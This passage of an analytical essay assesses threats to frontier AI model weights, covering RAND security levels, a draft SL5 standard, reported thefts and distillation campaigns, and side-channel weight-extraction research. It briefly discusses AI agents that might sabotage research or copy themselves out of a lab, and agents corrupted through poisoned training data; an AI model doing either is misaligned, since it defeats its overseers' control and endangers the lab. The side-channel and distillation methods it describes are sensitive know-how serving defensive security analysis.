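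The SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group founded in March 2025, has tried to turn RAND's highest security level into instructions for builders. The 100 members of its technical track include security engineers from leading AI companies, government security specialists and data-centre operators. The Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce* also mentions chip providers and national security leaders. In the draft standard of March 2026, Thiergart and colleagues thank Rob Joyce, a former cybersecurity director of the NSA, and the heads or deputy heads of information security at OpenAI and Anthropic. They note that these people don't necessarily endorse the whole draft.

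Thiergart and colleagues use RAND's definition of OC5 for their attacker instead of making a new estimate. But they aim to protect more than RAND's 2024 study did. Besides the weights, they cover research software, the data that goes into a model and the answers that come out. They want to keep all of these intact and available as well as secret, so their threat model includes sabotage.

Much of the physical protection comes from Intelligence Community Directive 705 (ICD 705), the US intelligence agencies' rules for rooms where people handle especially sensitive secrets. Under the draft, every system with a network path to the protected models must be in such a room. The walls, floor and ceiling form an unbroken barrier that also muffles sound. The room may have a window only where a safety code requires one, and the window must not open. The room must also have radio shielding and a filtered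 power supply. Staff may not bring in wireless devices, and they enter through a pair of interlocking doors. At least two authorised people must be present at all times.

The strictest rules apply to what Thiergart and colleagues call Weight Enclaves, the isolated parts of the air-gapped network where systems have direct access to the weights. Only cryptographically signed software that has passed tests may run there, and each enclave must fit within a single site. Researchers can still run less controlled experiments elsewhere on the network.

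Open experts can use secret knowledge they don't have by copying the agencies' building rules. The officials who wrote ICD 705 could find out what foreign eavesdroppers were able to do, and they turned their conclusions into requirements for walls, doors and filters. A builder can follow those requirements without knowing which attack each one is meant to stop. The draft also cites publicly posted copies of an NSA specification for shielded enclosures and of the NSA's 1992 test requirements for leaking signals. The Harrises therefore overstate somewhat when they complain that a company can't look up how much shielding is enough. But the 1992 requirements may be out of date, and they weren't written for a hall full of AI chips. Thiergart and colleagues suggest that SL5 may need an updated version of ICD 705, with additions for AI data centres.

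A commercial builder who followed the usual standards would probably miss the problem. According to the Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI*, current data-centre standards rarely recommend enough control over leaking signals for unclassified sites. The Foundation recommends starting from a proven set of rules and adding what AI requires. Thiergart and colleagues take this approach, writing their draft as a supplement to the US government's general catalogue of security controls.

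### What the draft standard leaves open

Thiergart and colleagues list the questions they couldn't settle and blame "conflicting expert perspectives or limited access to relevant information". An intelligence agency could probably help with several of them, because the answers depend heavily on what foreign services can do. One is how much the racks' shielding must weaken a signal. Another is whether commercial encryption devices are good enough or a site needs the kind that the NSA certifies for government use. A third is whether anyone can secure a long-distance link between two sites against a state, even with two encryption devices from different manufacturers in a row.

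By contrast, whether a company can vet its employees well enough depends at least as much on legal powers as on secret facts. The draft also lets a company's own security chief certify that its rooms meet the standard. It raises the question of whether this gives any meaningful assurance compared with government inspection, and the answer depends on incentives and competence. Nobody has a reliable way to detect data that an attacker has designed to corrupt a model. Thiergart and colleagues call this an open research problem, and a secret briefing on foreign spies would be unlikely to solve it.

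While these questions remain open, a project could still choose a site, plan rooms with space for shielding, order encryption devices from two suppliers and begin negotiating with chip manufacturers. It couldn't confidently write the final specification for the shielding. The open estimate is therefore usable for most early decisions, but it stops being sufficient at roughly the point where the Harrises say the agencies become indispensable.

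One way to depend less on estimates of the attacker is to begin with the system. Comer and Young (2026) did this in *Roadmap to Secure Data Centers*, a presentation on protecting an AI data centre from states. They used System-Theoretic Process Analysis, a method from safety engineering in which analysts start with the losses they can't accept and work back to the failures of control that could cause them. The method helped settle some arguments about security by putting users' needs in context. But Comer and Young found they could refine the plan accurately only with help from subject-matter experts, so they still needed people who knew about attacks.

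### RAND's later studies

In their 2026 study of stolen know-how, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues reused RAND's attacker classes with a new panel. They held a workshop in San Francisco in May 2025 with 20 experts, ten of whom contributed remotely in their own time. They identified 44 attacks, six of them new, including drawing information out of employees in conversation.

The experts in this study rated each attack as feasible or not, and the researchers combined these ratings and converted them to a scale from 1 to 5. A middle score probably means that the panel was divided, whereas in 2024 it meant roughly even odds of success. The two sets of scores aren't directly comparable, even though they look the same.

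The results show how much the threat depends on what an attacker wants. A glimpse of a screen can be enough to reveal a method, but it is at best a small step towards stealing weights. Human intelligence worried the experts most. They also rated several attacks as feasible even for OC1 amateurs, which succeed mainly because of the defender's mistakes, such as exposed passwords and badly configured systems. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues introduce radio shielding for rooms only at the fourth of their five security levels. RAND's 2024 rule also put defences against side channels at the fourth level, so shielding became necessary at the same point despite the different panel and target.

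RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (August 2026) describes a design for data centres that only run finished models. The design divides the system into strictly separate parts. It uses data diodes, which let information pass in only one direction, and mathematical proofs that critical components behave as intended. In 2024 RAND judged that nobody could yet achieve SL5, but it now thinks organisations could already build these centres with proven technology.

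This is progress, but only for a narrow purpose. RAND recommends the centres for national security, emergency response and pilot projects because they would have few connections and fixed software, and very few people could enter them. A superintelligence project would need to change its software constantly and train new models. Simplifying the system reduces the number of attacks to estimate, but a data diode does not stop signals leaking from the chips themselves.

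Open experts have also asked for classified information. For *AI Security Priorities*, Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) asked more than 20 leaders from industry, government and civil society what would do most to improve AI security. A national strategy to deter theft and sabotage ranked first in importance, and better sharing of threat information and incident reports ranked second. The paper also proposes that the government share classified threat intelligence with AI laboratories. Open experts evidently think that help from the agencies could improve their estimates.

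These studies also draw on a small group of people. Phil Venables, a former head of information security at Google Cloud, appears in the acknowledgements of RAND's 2024 study, the draft SL5 standard and *AI Security Priorities*. Vijay Bolina, who held the same job at Google DeepMind, helped with the first two and is an author of the third. Dan Lahav is an author of both RAND's 2024 study and *AI Security Priorities*. Where the three documents agree, the agreement partly reflects the same people's judgement, so it doesn't count as three independent confirmations.

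Some of these people also have a financial interest. Lahav co-founded Irregular, which tests AI laboratories' security, and Gekker and colleagues disclose that their recommendations could enlarge the company's market. They had the paper reviewed by people without such interests. The Harrises have a similar conflict because their firm advises the government, so neither side is disinterested. The open experts at least publish enough of their method for readers to check it for bias.

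### Does the scale still work when AI does the attacking?

RAND describes attackers by the number of skilled people, the time and the money behind an operation. AI agents, which carry out long tasks with little supervision, can do some of this skilled work. In an essay for IFP, an American think tank, RAND researchers warn that AI models will increasingly empower attackers with fewer resources. Gekker and colleagues likewise write that AI helps attackers find weaknesses and launch more attacks, but they hope defenders can use it to write safer code and check their systems.

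The definitions can partly accommodate this. RAND describes operations "comparable to" ten or 1,000 individuals, so three criminals whose software does the work of seven more professionals could count as OC3. The familiar labels would then be misleading, because someone RAND calls an amateur might be capable of much more than an OC1 attack.

The scores have aged less well. In 2024, RAND marked seven attacks that it thought could change very rapidly, namely deceiving staff, cracking passwords and the five attacks specific to AI. It didn't mark zero-days. If AI agents make it much easier to find unknown flaws, RAND's zero-day scores for the weaker attackers are now too low.

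AI also won't strengthen every kind of attack equally. A lone professional at OC2 might have AI agents that find flaws as well as a criminal gang at OC3 does. His score for individual zero-days should then rise from 2 to 4, but his score for bribery should stay at 1 because the agents don't give him the gang's money or contacts. He also still can't place an antenna next to a guarded building. RAND's scale has no class for him, because each class has all the abilities of the classes below it and he has only some of OC3's. A planner could account for him by adjusting the score for each attack separately.

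The strongest states already have the maximum zero-day scores of 5, so cheap expert labour would let them run more operations of that quality. A project that expected to rank just below a rival's few top targets might then face OC5-level software attacks anyway. The rival would have no more long-standing access, legal cover or intercepted communication than before, and it would have to divide its trained human agents among the extra operations.

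Open experts are well placed to estimate this part of the threat because they can let an AI agent attack a practice network and record how far it gets, all without a clearance. The result applies only to models the testers can obtain, and a foreign service may have a better model or a stolen one. The test also does not measure the risk from bribery or eavesdropping. But it replaces a guess about unpublished skill with a measurement, which averaging experts' estimates cannot do.

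AI agents inside the project are harder to place on RAND's scale. Thiergart and colleagues regard models that might sabotage research or copy themselves out of the laboratory as an insider threat, although their first draft contains no measures specifically against it. The human insiders in RAND's OC3 class have access but less expertise than a professional gang, whereas an AI agent that does the laboratory's research could have both access and expertise. If a foreign service corrupted such an agent through its training data, the service would have a skilled insider behind the air gap without recruiting anyone. RAND's definitions give no way to work out how many people such an agent should count as.

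## The view that exotic threats are overstated and ordinary theft matters more

Sceptics about exotic threats argue that a foreign service can nearly always get what it wants from an AI company by ordinary means, such as a bribe, a stolen password, an unpatched flaw or a customer account in a false name. This could be true even if a state could also pick up a chip's radio emissions through a wall. If the sceptics are right, a project that spends first on shielded rooms is guarding against the wrong attack. The dispute over who can judge secret methods would also matter less, since the methods that do the damage are mostly public knowledge.

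Much of the theory behind this view comes from international security scholars who studied older targets, such as power grids, uranium centrifuges, warships and fighter aircraft. Their arguments apply better to sabotage and stolen know-how than to stolen AI model weights.

### Why a state would hold its best methods back

As the Harrises point out, states have good reason to hide new ways into machines. Using such a method also puts it at risk, because the victim may notice the attack, study it and publish a fix. The attacker could then lose access to many other targets. Sceptics conclude that an intelligence service with a rare method will save it for targets it can't reach any other way.

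Rob Joyce supported this view in January 2016, when he led the NSA's hacking unit. He told a security conference that persistence and focus would get an attacker into any large network without zero-days, and that other routes were easier, less risky and often more productive. He may have played down his agency's rarest tools a little, because he wanted his audience to fix basic weaknesses and had no reason to advertise those tools. But he knew from running such operations how states break in.

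*Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), by the AI company Anthropic, describes a Russian campaign that fits his account. Anthropic links the hackers to Midnight Blizzard, a group that Western governments connect to Russian intelligence. They targeted more than 20 organisations, mostly Ukrainian and European government bodies and defence companies. They mainly got in by tricking people into approving the attackers' access on a genuine sign-in page. They also used stolen administrator passwords to redirect guests on hotel Wi-Fi to servers that offered malicious software. They relied mostly on deception even though they had more advanced tools, such as a chain of iPhone exploits.

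Those victims used email and cloud accounts that anyone on the internet could try to break into. The campaign is weak evidence of what the same service would do if the only copy of what it wanted were on an isolated network protected by guards. A service that prefers the easiest method that works will favour ordinary methods only while they work.

### The limits of covert operations

Lennart Maschmeyer's *The Subversive Trilemma* (2021) gives a reason to think hacking is less effective than its reputation suggests. Maschmeyer argues that hackers must trade off speed, intensity and control because they work inside systems that others designed and control, and usually have to stay unnoticed until the operation takes effect. Hackers who hurry have less time to learn the system and make more mistakes. Aiming for a large effect makes them more likely to be caught, or to cause damage that spreads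 beyond the target. Careful preparation reduces these risks but can take months or years.

His evidence comes from Russian operations against Ukraine. The hackers who cut electricity in western Ukraine in December 2015 had prepared for many months, and engineers restored it within hours. The NotPetya malware of June 2017 moved quickly and did enormous damage, but it spread beyond Ukraine to companies around the world, including some in Russia.

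In *Stuxnet and the Limits of Cyber Warfare* (2013), Jon Lindsay reached the related conclusion that complex cyberattacks are harder, and defence more feasible, than many people assume, and that such attacks mainly help states that are already strong. Stuxnet, a computer worm that most analysts attribute to the United States and Israel, damaged about a thousand centrifuges at Iran's uranium enrichment plant in Natanz before security researchers identified it in 2010. The attackers needed years of work and detailed intelligence about the plant's equipment. To stay hidden, they made the damage look like ordinary breakdowns, which limited how much they could destroy. Iran replaced the machines and went on enriching uranium.

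That should reassure a project worried about criminals or small states, but less so one worried about China or Russia, which are already strong. Stuxnet also reached a plant whose control systems had no connection to the internet. A setback that a nuclear programme can recover from within a year could decide a race between two AI projects only months apart.

The trade-offs change when the attacker wants to steal. If a model's weights fill two terabytes and a hidden program sends them out at one megabyte per second, copying them takes about 23 days. At ten times that speed it takes just over two days, but the extra traffic is easier to notice. A defender can make this trade-off harder for the thief by capping how much data may leave. But a patient thief can give up speed to stay hidden, and a password or a description of a training method takes up very little data. Maschmeyer's argument therefore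 applies most to an attacker who wants a whole model quickly or wants to do lasting damage, and least to one who listens quietly for years.

### Whether a thief could use what it stole

Andrea and Mauro Gilli argue in *Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet* (2019) that weapons have become so complex that a rival can no longer build them from stolen plans. Much of what engineers know is tacit knowledge, skill and judgement that they acquire by doing the work and never fully write down. The Gillis compare China with Germany, which quickly built battleships to match Britain's *Dreadnought* before the First World War. A century later, China struggled to match the American F-22 stealth fighter, although it could use computer espionage and had access to far more information.

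Weights are different because a copy works as well as the original. Some developers publish their models' weights, and companies all over the world run these "open-weight" models without the developers' help. Running a leading model can require demanding engineering, but many firms already do this kind of work.

The Gillis argument regains some force after the theft, because the copied model doesn't improve by itself. A thief who wants a better one needs data, training methods and experienced staff. If the victim keeps advancing, the stolen model will soon be out of date. A superintelligence could remove this limit as well. By definition it would surpass human researchers, so a thief with enough computers could use it to develop its successor.

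Today's models already supply some of the knowledge that imitators lack. Anthropic found that employees of the Chinese company Alibaba had used its Claude models to help build training environments and do research on model architecture. The Russian hackers, who used AI throughout their campaign, stole the development software for a drone's vision system and spent several days reverse-engineering it. Anthropic reports that the hackers recovered the product's architecture, hardware parts list and supplier names. They were still far from manufacturing a drone, but they had shortened one of the steps the Gillis' argument relies on.

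### What people have stolen, or tried to

The best-documented theft from an AI company needed no special equipment. In March 2024, a grand jury indicted Linwei Ding, a Google software engineer, for stealing trade secrets. Prosecutors then alleged that he took more than 500 confidential files, according to Silicon Valley Daily's *Google Engineer Charged With Sending AI Secrets to China* (2024). They raised the count to more than 1,000 by the second indictment, in February 2025. According to the Justice Department's announcement, EIN Presswire's *Superseding Indictment Charges Chinese National in Relation to Alleged Plan to Steal*, Ding uploaded the files to his own Google Cloud account between about May 2022 and May 2023 while secretly working with two Chinese technology companies, one of which he had founded.

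Ding hid this by equally simple means. ABC News' *Ex-Google software engineer charged with stealing AI technology while working with Chinese* reports prosecutors' claim that a colleague scanned his badge at a Google building while Ding was in China. Three days after Ding resigned, Google learned that he headed a Chinese company.

A federal jury convicted Ding in January 2026 on all 14 counts, seven of economic espionage and seven of theft of trade secrets. Economic espionage requires that he intended or knew the theft would benefit a foreign government, but not that a government sent him. The files covered Google's AI chips, the network cards that connect them and the software that makes thousands of chips work as one computer. The Gillis' argument applies well to such designs, because a company that has them must still get the chips made and the system running.

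#### Distillation through customer accounts

Distillation, or training one model on another's answers, lets a rival acquire some of a model's abilities without obtaining its weights. Developers often distill their own models, which is legitimate. Distillation becomes a form of theft when a company hides its identity and distills a competitor's model without permission.

ExecutiveGov described a warning about Chinese distillation from the NSA, the FBI and CISA (the US government's civilian cybersecurity agency), which Townsend (2026) reported on 9 September in *US Agencies Warn China Is Systematically Extracting Frontier AI Capabilities*. Anthropic describes the campaigns against its own models in much more detail. Anthropic reports that resellers open thousands of accounts with false identities and stolen payment cards, or use access keys stolen from real customers, to pass on questions from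 companies it doesn't serve. Several of these companies wanted Claude's step-by-step reasoning, which is particularly useful for training. Alibaba, for example, added the same instruction to every request to make the model write out its reasoning before the answer.

| Company | Period in 2026 | Exchanges that Anthropic attributes to it |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May to July | over 151 million |
| Moonshot | May to July | over 23 million |
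| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | over 12.1 million |
| Zhipu | 17 days in June and July | over 3.4 million |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | over 400,000 |

These are Anthropic's own figures, and Anthropic competes with the companies it accuses. It attributes the campaigns to them with high confidence but publishes too little of the underlying data for outsiders to check. The American agencies' warning supports the general charge, but neither it nor Anthropic's figures prove that the Chinese government ordered the copying.

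Sceptics see the size of these campaigns as strong evidence that cheap ways of copying models are available and widely used. But distillation copies only part of a model's ability, and it works only on models that outsiders can query. Anthropic saw no attempts against Mythos 5 or Mythos Preview, which it doesn't offer to the general public. Distillation is the most common form of copying from today's AI companies, but a superintelligence project with no customers would not be exposed to it, so these campaigns are of little help in predicting the attacks such a project would face.

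#### The recorder in the conference room

On 30 September 2026, OpenAI's security staff found a thumb-sized recording device in a San Francisco conference room where executives met government officials. Somebody had folded it in toilet paper and plugged it into the back of a television, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Here's what we know about the man who allegedly bugged an OpenAI* (2026). On 9 October the Justice Department arrested one of the company's engineers and charged him with illegally using an electronic device to intercept conversations. Prosecutors allege that he asked a chatbot how to build the recorder, make it respond to speech and encrypt its memory card.

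Investigators believe the device had been in place for about two days. They say the engineer had no permission to enter the room, and that security staff later found a second, similar recorder in his bag. National Herald's *US charges OpenAI engineer over alleged attempt to record confidential meetings* stresses that no court has tested these claims. The engineer is a Saudi citizen, but the complaint doesn't establish that the Saudi government directed the recording or took part in it, and his lawyer denies any foreign plot. OpenAI said it had no sign that he had improperly accessed or taken model weights. Jay Clayton, the head of the Super Intelligence Force, cited the case as a sign of how far people will go, but Asianet Newsable notes that he didn't call it state-sponsored.

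Whatever the motive, the alleged method required only one employee with a badge and a small recorder to listen in on confidential meetings. Shielded walls alone wouldn't have stopped a device that stored its recordings until someone collected it, but a ban on bringing in electronics, combined with regular searches, might have.

#### Known flaws in government networks

In the last case, the targets were intelligence agencies themselves. On 4 December 2026 the New York Times reported that hackers linked to China had probably broken into several American government systems. Officials were "quite confident" about one of these, an unclassified system that the CIA and other agencies use to analyse public information, according to Inquisitr's *China-linked hackers likely used AI tool Artex to breach CIA and FBI* (2026). Another was the FBI's National Crime Information Center, a national police database.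 Hot Air's *China Hacked the CIA and FBI* (2026) quotes the newspaper's reporting that the breach of the unclassified system also affected the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, which Clayton heads.

The hackers probably used Artex, an AI tool that a Chinese engineer had released that summer to help organisations defend themselves. It can automate attacks on many organisations in quick succession. Artex typically makes many attempts to exploit known flaws that its targets haven't patched, according to Hindustan Times' *China-linked hackers likely breached US agencies like FBI and CIA, using AI*. If the hackers got in this way, they reached the networks of American intelligence agencies without using a zero-day.

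The accounts of the breaches come from anonymous officials, and AsiaOne's *China-linked hackers used AI to breach US agencies, NYT reports* (2026) notes that China routinely denies such accusations. It isn't clear how much the breaches mattered or whether they were more than opportunistic probing. The people who described the breach of the analysis system said that it hadn't put classified material at risk. The sceptics can therefore claim that ordinary attacks work even against spy agencies, at least on the systems they protect less strictly. A superintelligence project would be wise to assume that its own office network is equally exposed. It should keep its weights on a more strictly protected network, of the kind that nobody claims Artex reached.

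### How well the leading laboratories defend themselves

A state has little need for exotic methods against a company with moderate defences, and the leading AI companies seem to have moderate defences. The Financial Times reported on 4 December 2026 that OpenAI and Anthropic were at or just below SL3, the security level that RAND thinks can likely thwart criminal gangs and insiders. The newspaper relied on two people familiar with the matter, and Reuters couldn't verify the report, according to the Reuters summary carried by Daily Sabah.

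Brianna Rosen, who used to work for the National Security Council and has examined how well the companies protect themselves, puts them lower, saying that they were "not even fully" at SL3. Gupta quotes her in *OpenAI and Anthropic systems vulnerable to Chinese and other government hackers*, along with Anne Neuberger, a former deputy national security adviser, who thinks the government should require the companies to do more. Rosen wants the government to give the companies classified threat assessments and specialised help. She warns that isolating systems and restricting staff access could slow the companies' work on their models.

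Anthropic disputes the basis of the rating more than the conclusion. According to AsiaOne, Anthropic told Reuters that RAND had made the assessments without access to the company's systems, and that the company keeps some details of its defences private to avoid helping attackers. RAND didn't respond. An outside assessment can miss both hidden protections and hidden flaws, so the exact level is uncertain.

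Anthropic's own risk report, published on 14 August 2026, also supports this view (The Next Web, *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*). A security blogger who read all 186 pages found that Anthropic designed its current protection for model weights against criminal groups, politically motivated hackers and corporate spies (ai.rud.is, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*, 2026). The protection expressly excludes sophisticated insiders and governments that can combine several new zero-days. Anthropic believes that no leading AI developer can yet stop such attackers.

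Anthropic calls this protection ASL-3, a label from its own safety policy that is easy to confuse with RAND's separate SL3. SL3 is meant to withstand insiders, whereas Anthropic excludes sophisticated insiders from the threats ASL-3 covers. This makes Rosen's judgement that the company falls short of SL3 more believable.

The risk report lists ten controls on the weights, including limits on outgoing data, two-person approval for access, and hourly logins for the most powerful accounts. Anthropic has blacked out its caveats about six of the ten, so outsiders can't tell which controls are weak.

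An incident from April 2026 shows that people can gain unauthorized access to AI models without a state's backing. According to ai.rud.is, contractors at firms that label data for Anthropic exploited a flaw in a data-collection platform and obtained a badly protected access key. For about two weeks the key worked on several models, including Mythos Preview, which the public couldn't use. The contractors could use the models but didn't get the weights. Anthropic contained the incident within 90 minutes of learning about it and closed off the route the same day.

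AI companies are now recruiting people who know how states attack. Constantin (2026) reported in November that OpenAI had hired from the CIA, in *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage*. Former officers can bring experience of recruitment, deception and break-ins, which matters most if the sceptics are right that ordinary theft is a bigger threat than exotic attacks. They can't lawfully share secrets they learned in their old jobs.

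The laboratories' weak security is good evidence that exotic threats are overstated today. A foreign service that can phish an employee or exploit a contractor's platform has no reason to set up an antenna outside. But a project aiming for SL5 would be designed to stop such attacks, so the laboratories' current weakness is a much poorer guide to which attacks would succeed there.

### Undetected attacks and closed routes

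The record that sceptics rely on contains only attacks that somebody noticed. Ding left files in a cloud account, the distillers left millions of requests in Anthropic's logs, and whoever hid the recorder left it behind a television. An antenna outside a building can pick up radio signals without leaving any trace on the victim's computers. Anthropic's threat report is even narrower, since it covers operations in which the attackers used Anthropic's models, so it would probably include phishing campaigns but not radio interception from a van.

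If exotic attacks are much harder to detect, their absence from public cases is only weak evidence that they don't happen. Sceptics can fairly reply that many ordinary thefts also go unnoticed, and that officials have overestimated secret abilities before. Public cases therefore show that ordinary methods are common, but not what share of all successful attacks they make up.

Another reply is that states prefer ordinary methods today but might turn to exotic ones if the ordinary ones stopped working. Suppose, with invented figures, that an attempt to recruit an insider costs $1 million and succeeds 80 percent of the time, for an average of $1.25 million per success. A side-channel operation costs $20 million and succeeds 40 percent of the time, or $50 million per success, so the attacker chooses recruitment. If better vetting and access controls cut recruitment's chance of success below 2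 percent, it costs more than $50 million per success and the side channel becomes the cheaper option.

The sceptics are right for most of that range. Even cutting bribery's success rate to a tenth wouldn't make the exotic attack worthwhile. But a top-priority operation on RAND's scale has a budget of up to $1 billion, enough to try both methods at once. A state would then worry less about money than about exposing a rare method, and it might accept that risk to obtain a superintelligence.

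Anthropic warns in the risk report, as summarised by ai.rud.is, that stricter customer checks and protections against distillation make the harder method of stealing the weights comparatively more attractive. It has already seen a smaller shift of this kind. Researchers at the Chinese company Zhipu tried to copy the hacking skills of Fable, the most capable Claude model on general sale, but gave up when its safeguards spoiled their results. Anthropic reports that they switched to an older Claude model and another American company's leading model because they judged the safeguards there to be weaker.

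Zhipu moved to an easier target and kept the same method, as sceptics would expect. This gives a commercial laboratory a good reason to be better defended than its competitors. But a superintelligence project might hold the only model of its kind. A rival state then couldn't get the same thing from a weaker company, and would have to find another way into the project or do without.

Exotic methods can also become ordinary. The Russian campaign used AI agents to rebuild malicious software whenever a security product detected it, work that once took skilled programmers. Daily Sabah reports that in early December 2026 the NSA called unspecified discoveries by AI companies a "significant threat" to encryption, although a joint statement with other officials described the risk as neither immediate nor widespread. Methods that consist of software or mathematics can become easy to carry out within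 a few years, so a planner who leaves them out because they are rare today is predicting how AI will develop as well as how spies will behave.

The main question is whether a defender can close the ordinary routes well enough for the exotic ones to matter. Sceptics have a strong point, because people must work at the site and foreign services are very good at recruiting people. RAND's experts gave every human intelligence attack the top score at OC5, though they were judging an ordinary company with few protections. Requiring two people for every sensitive step and limiting outgoing data would make a single recruit much less useful for copying terabytes of weights.

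The recruit could also help with a side-channel attack. An eavesdropper outside the fence has to pick up a chip's faint signals through walls and across a car park. An employee or a supplier's technician could leave a small sensor a few centimetres from the machine and collect it later, much as prosecutors say the OpenAI engineer did with his recorder. This attack would combine ordinary bribery with exotic measurement, so a threat model that treats the two as alternatives would miss it.

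## Whether side channels could leak a model

A sensor hidden beside a chip helps a foreign intelligence service only if the chip's signals carry something worth stealing. The Harrises think it plausible that some states can copy a model's weights directly from such signals. Outsiders can test much of this claim because it depends on physical quantities: how much data the attacker needs, how fast a signal can carry it, and how much the signal weakens on the way.

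### The bandwidth argument

According to RAND, many people consider direct theft through a side channel infeasible because model weights are so large and side channels carry so little data. Suppose a model's weights fill one terabyte, or 8 × 10¹² bits. An eavesdropper would need about 2,500 years to collect them at 100 bits a second, 93 days at one megabit (a million bits) a second, and 2.2 hours at one gigabit (a billion bits) a second. But the eavesdropper could collect a 256-bit encryption key in less than three seconds, even at 100 bits a second.

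Public experiments suggest that 100 bits a second is a reasonable starting estimate for the leak rate. RAND lists several in which malicious software on an isolated computer sends data out by making the memory, a cable or the internal speaker emit signals. In one of these, AIR-FI, Mordechai Guri of Ben-Gurion University reached up to 100 bits a second over a few metres. His software deliberately encoded data for a receiver, a method known as a covert channel. An eavesdropper outside an untampered machine has a harder task because they can use only the signals it happens to leak.

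Methods for stealing keys this way are publicly known. RAND cites researchers who extracted decryption keys from outside a room with equipment that cost $3,000. A key only unlocks an encrypted copy of the model, so the thief still has to get that copy another way, such as by stealing a backup drive. A leaked key therefore does the most damage at a site that has lost track of its copies.

The bandwidth argument is reassuring about weights, but not about know-how that a person could say aloud or type. Researchers at the leading laboratories told the Harrises that a single insight might make training ten times more efficient, and that one expert could explain it to another in ten minutes. Ten minutes of speech is roughly 1,500 words, or about 72,000 bits as plain text, which a side channel running at 100 bits a second could leak in 12 minutes.

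### What limits the rate

In 1948 the mathematician Claude Shannon worked out the most data that a noisy channel can carry without errors:

C = B × log₂(1 + S/N)

C is the capacity in bits per second, B is the bandwidth in hertz (the width of the frequency band the receiver picks up), S is the signal power and N is the noise power. With a bandwidth of two million hertz and a signal as strong as the noise, the limit is two million bits per second. The limit falls to about 2,900 bits per second if the signal is a thousand times weaker than the noise, and to about three if it is a million times weaker.

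For weak signals, capacity is nearly proportional to the signal's power. Once a radio wave is well away from its source, its power in open air falls with the square of the distance, so an antenna 100 metres away receives 10,000 times less power than one at one metre. A weak signal that could carry a megabit a second at one metre could carry only about 100 bits a second at 100 metres. A theft that would take 93 days from the next room would take 2,500 years from the car park, even without walls to weaken the signal.

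Shannon's formula gives the limit for a sender who encodes the message as well as possible. A chip that leaks by accident doesn't do that, so an eavesdropper will normally get much less than the limit. But the formula alone doesn't rule out the theft of weights. Over a bandwidth of one billion hertz, a megabit a second could get through even if the signal were 1,400 times weaker than the noise. The argument that such theft is infeasible depends on measurements of how strongly real chips leak at realistic distances.

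A secret advance would have to change one of the quantities in the formula or get closer to the limit the formula sets. Better statistical methods get closer to the limit. Public researchers are still improving theirs quickly, so a well-funded intelligence service may well be ahead of them. Larger antennas can collect more of the signal, but a very large one is hard to hide near a guarded site. Noise is harder to reduce because everything at room temperature, including the building the antenna points at, gives off some radio noise.

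An attacker can also learn more by recording for longer. A finished model uses the same weights every time it runs, so an eavesdropper can record the same calculation repeatedly and average the recordings, which cancels much of the random noise. During training the weights change at every step, so the eavesdropper has much less to average. A model in daily use is therefore an easier target for this kind of eavesdropping, although the most valuable model may be the one still in training.

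An attacker would gain the most by placing sensors beside the chips, as a recruited technician could, or by tampering with the hardware to make it transmit data. A state with such access would need no unusual knowledge of physics.

### What researchers have recovered from chips

An AI chip spends most of its time multiplying inputs by weights. If an attacker knows the inputs, they can guess a weight, predict how the chip's power use or radio emission would vary under that guess, and compare the prediction with recordings. With enough recordings, the correct guess should match best. In 2019 Lejla Batina and three colleagues used electromagnetic signals to recover the structure and weights of small neural networks on microcontrollers, the simple chips found in household devices.

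Researchers have since moved on to graphics processors (GPUs), the type of chip that runs most large models. *Securing Deep Learning Hardware* (2026), a survey of the field, describes a 2025 experiment called BarraCUDA on Nvidia's Jetson Nano, a small computer for robots and cameras. The researchers placed a probe close to the GPU and made about 15 million recordings over ten days. They recovered weights from a type of network mostly used for images, but they already knew the network's structure and could choose its inputs.

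Some of the same researchers improved on this a year later in *Kraken* (Horvath, Shumailov and colleagues, 2026). They attacked the circuits that modern GPUs use for most AI calculations, on the newer Jetson Orin Nano, and modelled the combined power use of groups of 32 parallel calculations instead of a single one. They recovered all 288 weights in one layer of a tiny network, using an average of 100,000 to 300,000 recordings instead of millions. Combining several moments at which the chip used the same weight reduced this to about 10,000 in one example.

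Such rapid public progress is the best reason to take secret progress seriously. But a model with a trillion weights has about 3.5 billion times as many weights as that layer. The researchers also worked on a bare chip and could set most of the inputs to zero to isolate one weight at a time. A data-centre chip normally sits beneath a cooler, and removing the cooler may make the chip overheat and shut down. In a language model, the first layer converts the user's words into fixed lists of numbers, so an attacker can't choose the inputs to later calculations in the same way.

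*Guess My Weight* (2026) recovered a single 32-bit weight from power measurements with only a few hundred recordings of the target. It used a profiled attack, in which the attacker first studies how a similar device leaks. A state could realistically do this by buying the same chips as a laboratory and practising on them. The main difficulty is that a large chip handles many weights at once. According to *Influence of Parallelism in Vector-Multiplication Units on Correlation Power Analysis* (2026), the attacker must then either guess all the weights in use at a given moment together or place a probe close enough to pick out one part of the chip.

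#### One metre from a graphics card

The published result closest to the Harrises' claim is also from Horvath and colleagues. They ran Llama 3.2 1B, a public language model with about a billion weights, on an RTX 4090, a powerful desktop graphics card. An antenna a metre away, behind glass, picked up signals that depended on the weights.

Horvath and colleagues gave the attacker a lot of help in their test. They assumed the attacker already knew seven neighbouring weights and had to find only the eighth, from 5,106 possible values. They made two million recordings and repeated the test in three parts of the model's first layer. The correct value ranked first in one part, fifth in another and twelfth in the third. At 25 centimetres with no glass, half as many recordings gave better results. The researchers conclude that the leak exists at a distance but that exploiting it is "not yet practical".

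The same two million recordings contain traces of many weights, so an attacker would not need another two million for each weight. The calculation is the larger obstacle. The researchers estimate that finding one weight of this kind could take up to 2⁴⁴ guesses, or about 18 trillion, even if the attacker could hold the other inputs steady. For a trillion weights, that would be about 1.8 × 10²⁵ guesses. Epoch AI, a research organisation, estimates that training GPT-4 took about 2 × 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, and testing each guess against thousands of recordings takes many operations. At that rate, stealing the model would need much more computing than training one. A better method could enormously reduce the number of guesses, but the thief would need both that method and a stronger signal.

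Horvath and colleagues mention that a model is an easier target if its developer made it by adapting a public one. Many developers do this with LoRA, a technique that trains a small set of additional weights, so an eavesdropper who has the public model needs only those weights. A superintelligence project would presumably keep its base model secret. But if the project updated its model with LoRA, an intelligence service that had stolen an earlier version by ordinary means might also need only the additional weights.

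#### How far this is from a frontier cluster

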